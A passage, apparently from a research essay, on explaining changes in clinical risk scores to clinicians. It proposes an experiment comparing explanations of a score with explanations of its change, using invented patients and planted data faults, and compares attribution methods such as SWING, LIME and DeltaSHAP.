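The nearest precedent is still the 2019 work of Hardt and colleagues, in which raters judged how useful they found explanations of a rise in risk. But Nagendran and colleagues found that such ratings do not predict behavior. The system tested in nephrology and obstetrics showed clinicians a chart of the patient's risk over time beside a list of risk factors. The chart shows that the risk has changed, but neither the chart nor the list appears to show how much each measurement contributed to the change.

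An experiment could use pairs like the invented Patients A and B, who both have a risk of 50%, but A's fell from 90% and B's rose from 10%. Researchers would randomly assign clinicians to see an explanation of either the score or the change, and ask what they would do next. Some of the changes should come from faults, such as a temperature in the wrong units or a delayed response to an old result, to test whether clinicians notice. The experiment could borrow the realistic setting of *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, in which physicians examined mannequins representing six sepsis patients, with an experimenter playing the nurse, and prescribed treatment for the next hour.

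A third group should see only the two risk scores and the recent readings. A clinician who knows that the risk has fallen from 90% to 50% and that blood pressure has recovered may need no attribution method to connect them. Including explanations from SWING and from LIME, which came last on CPD in the decompensation test, would show whether doing well in removal tests matters to the people using the explanations. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a study of Australian critical-care clinicians, examined how they respond when methods explain the same prediction differently. Such disagreements would be common in explanations of changes in risk, since SWING and DeltaSHAP can disagree even about a model that only adds up three readings.
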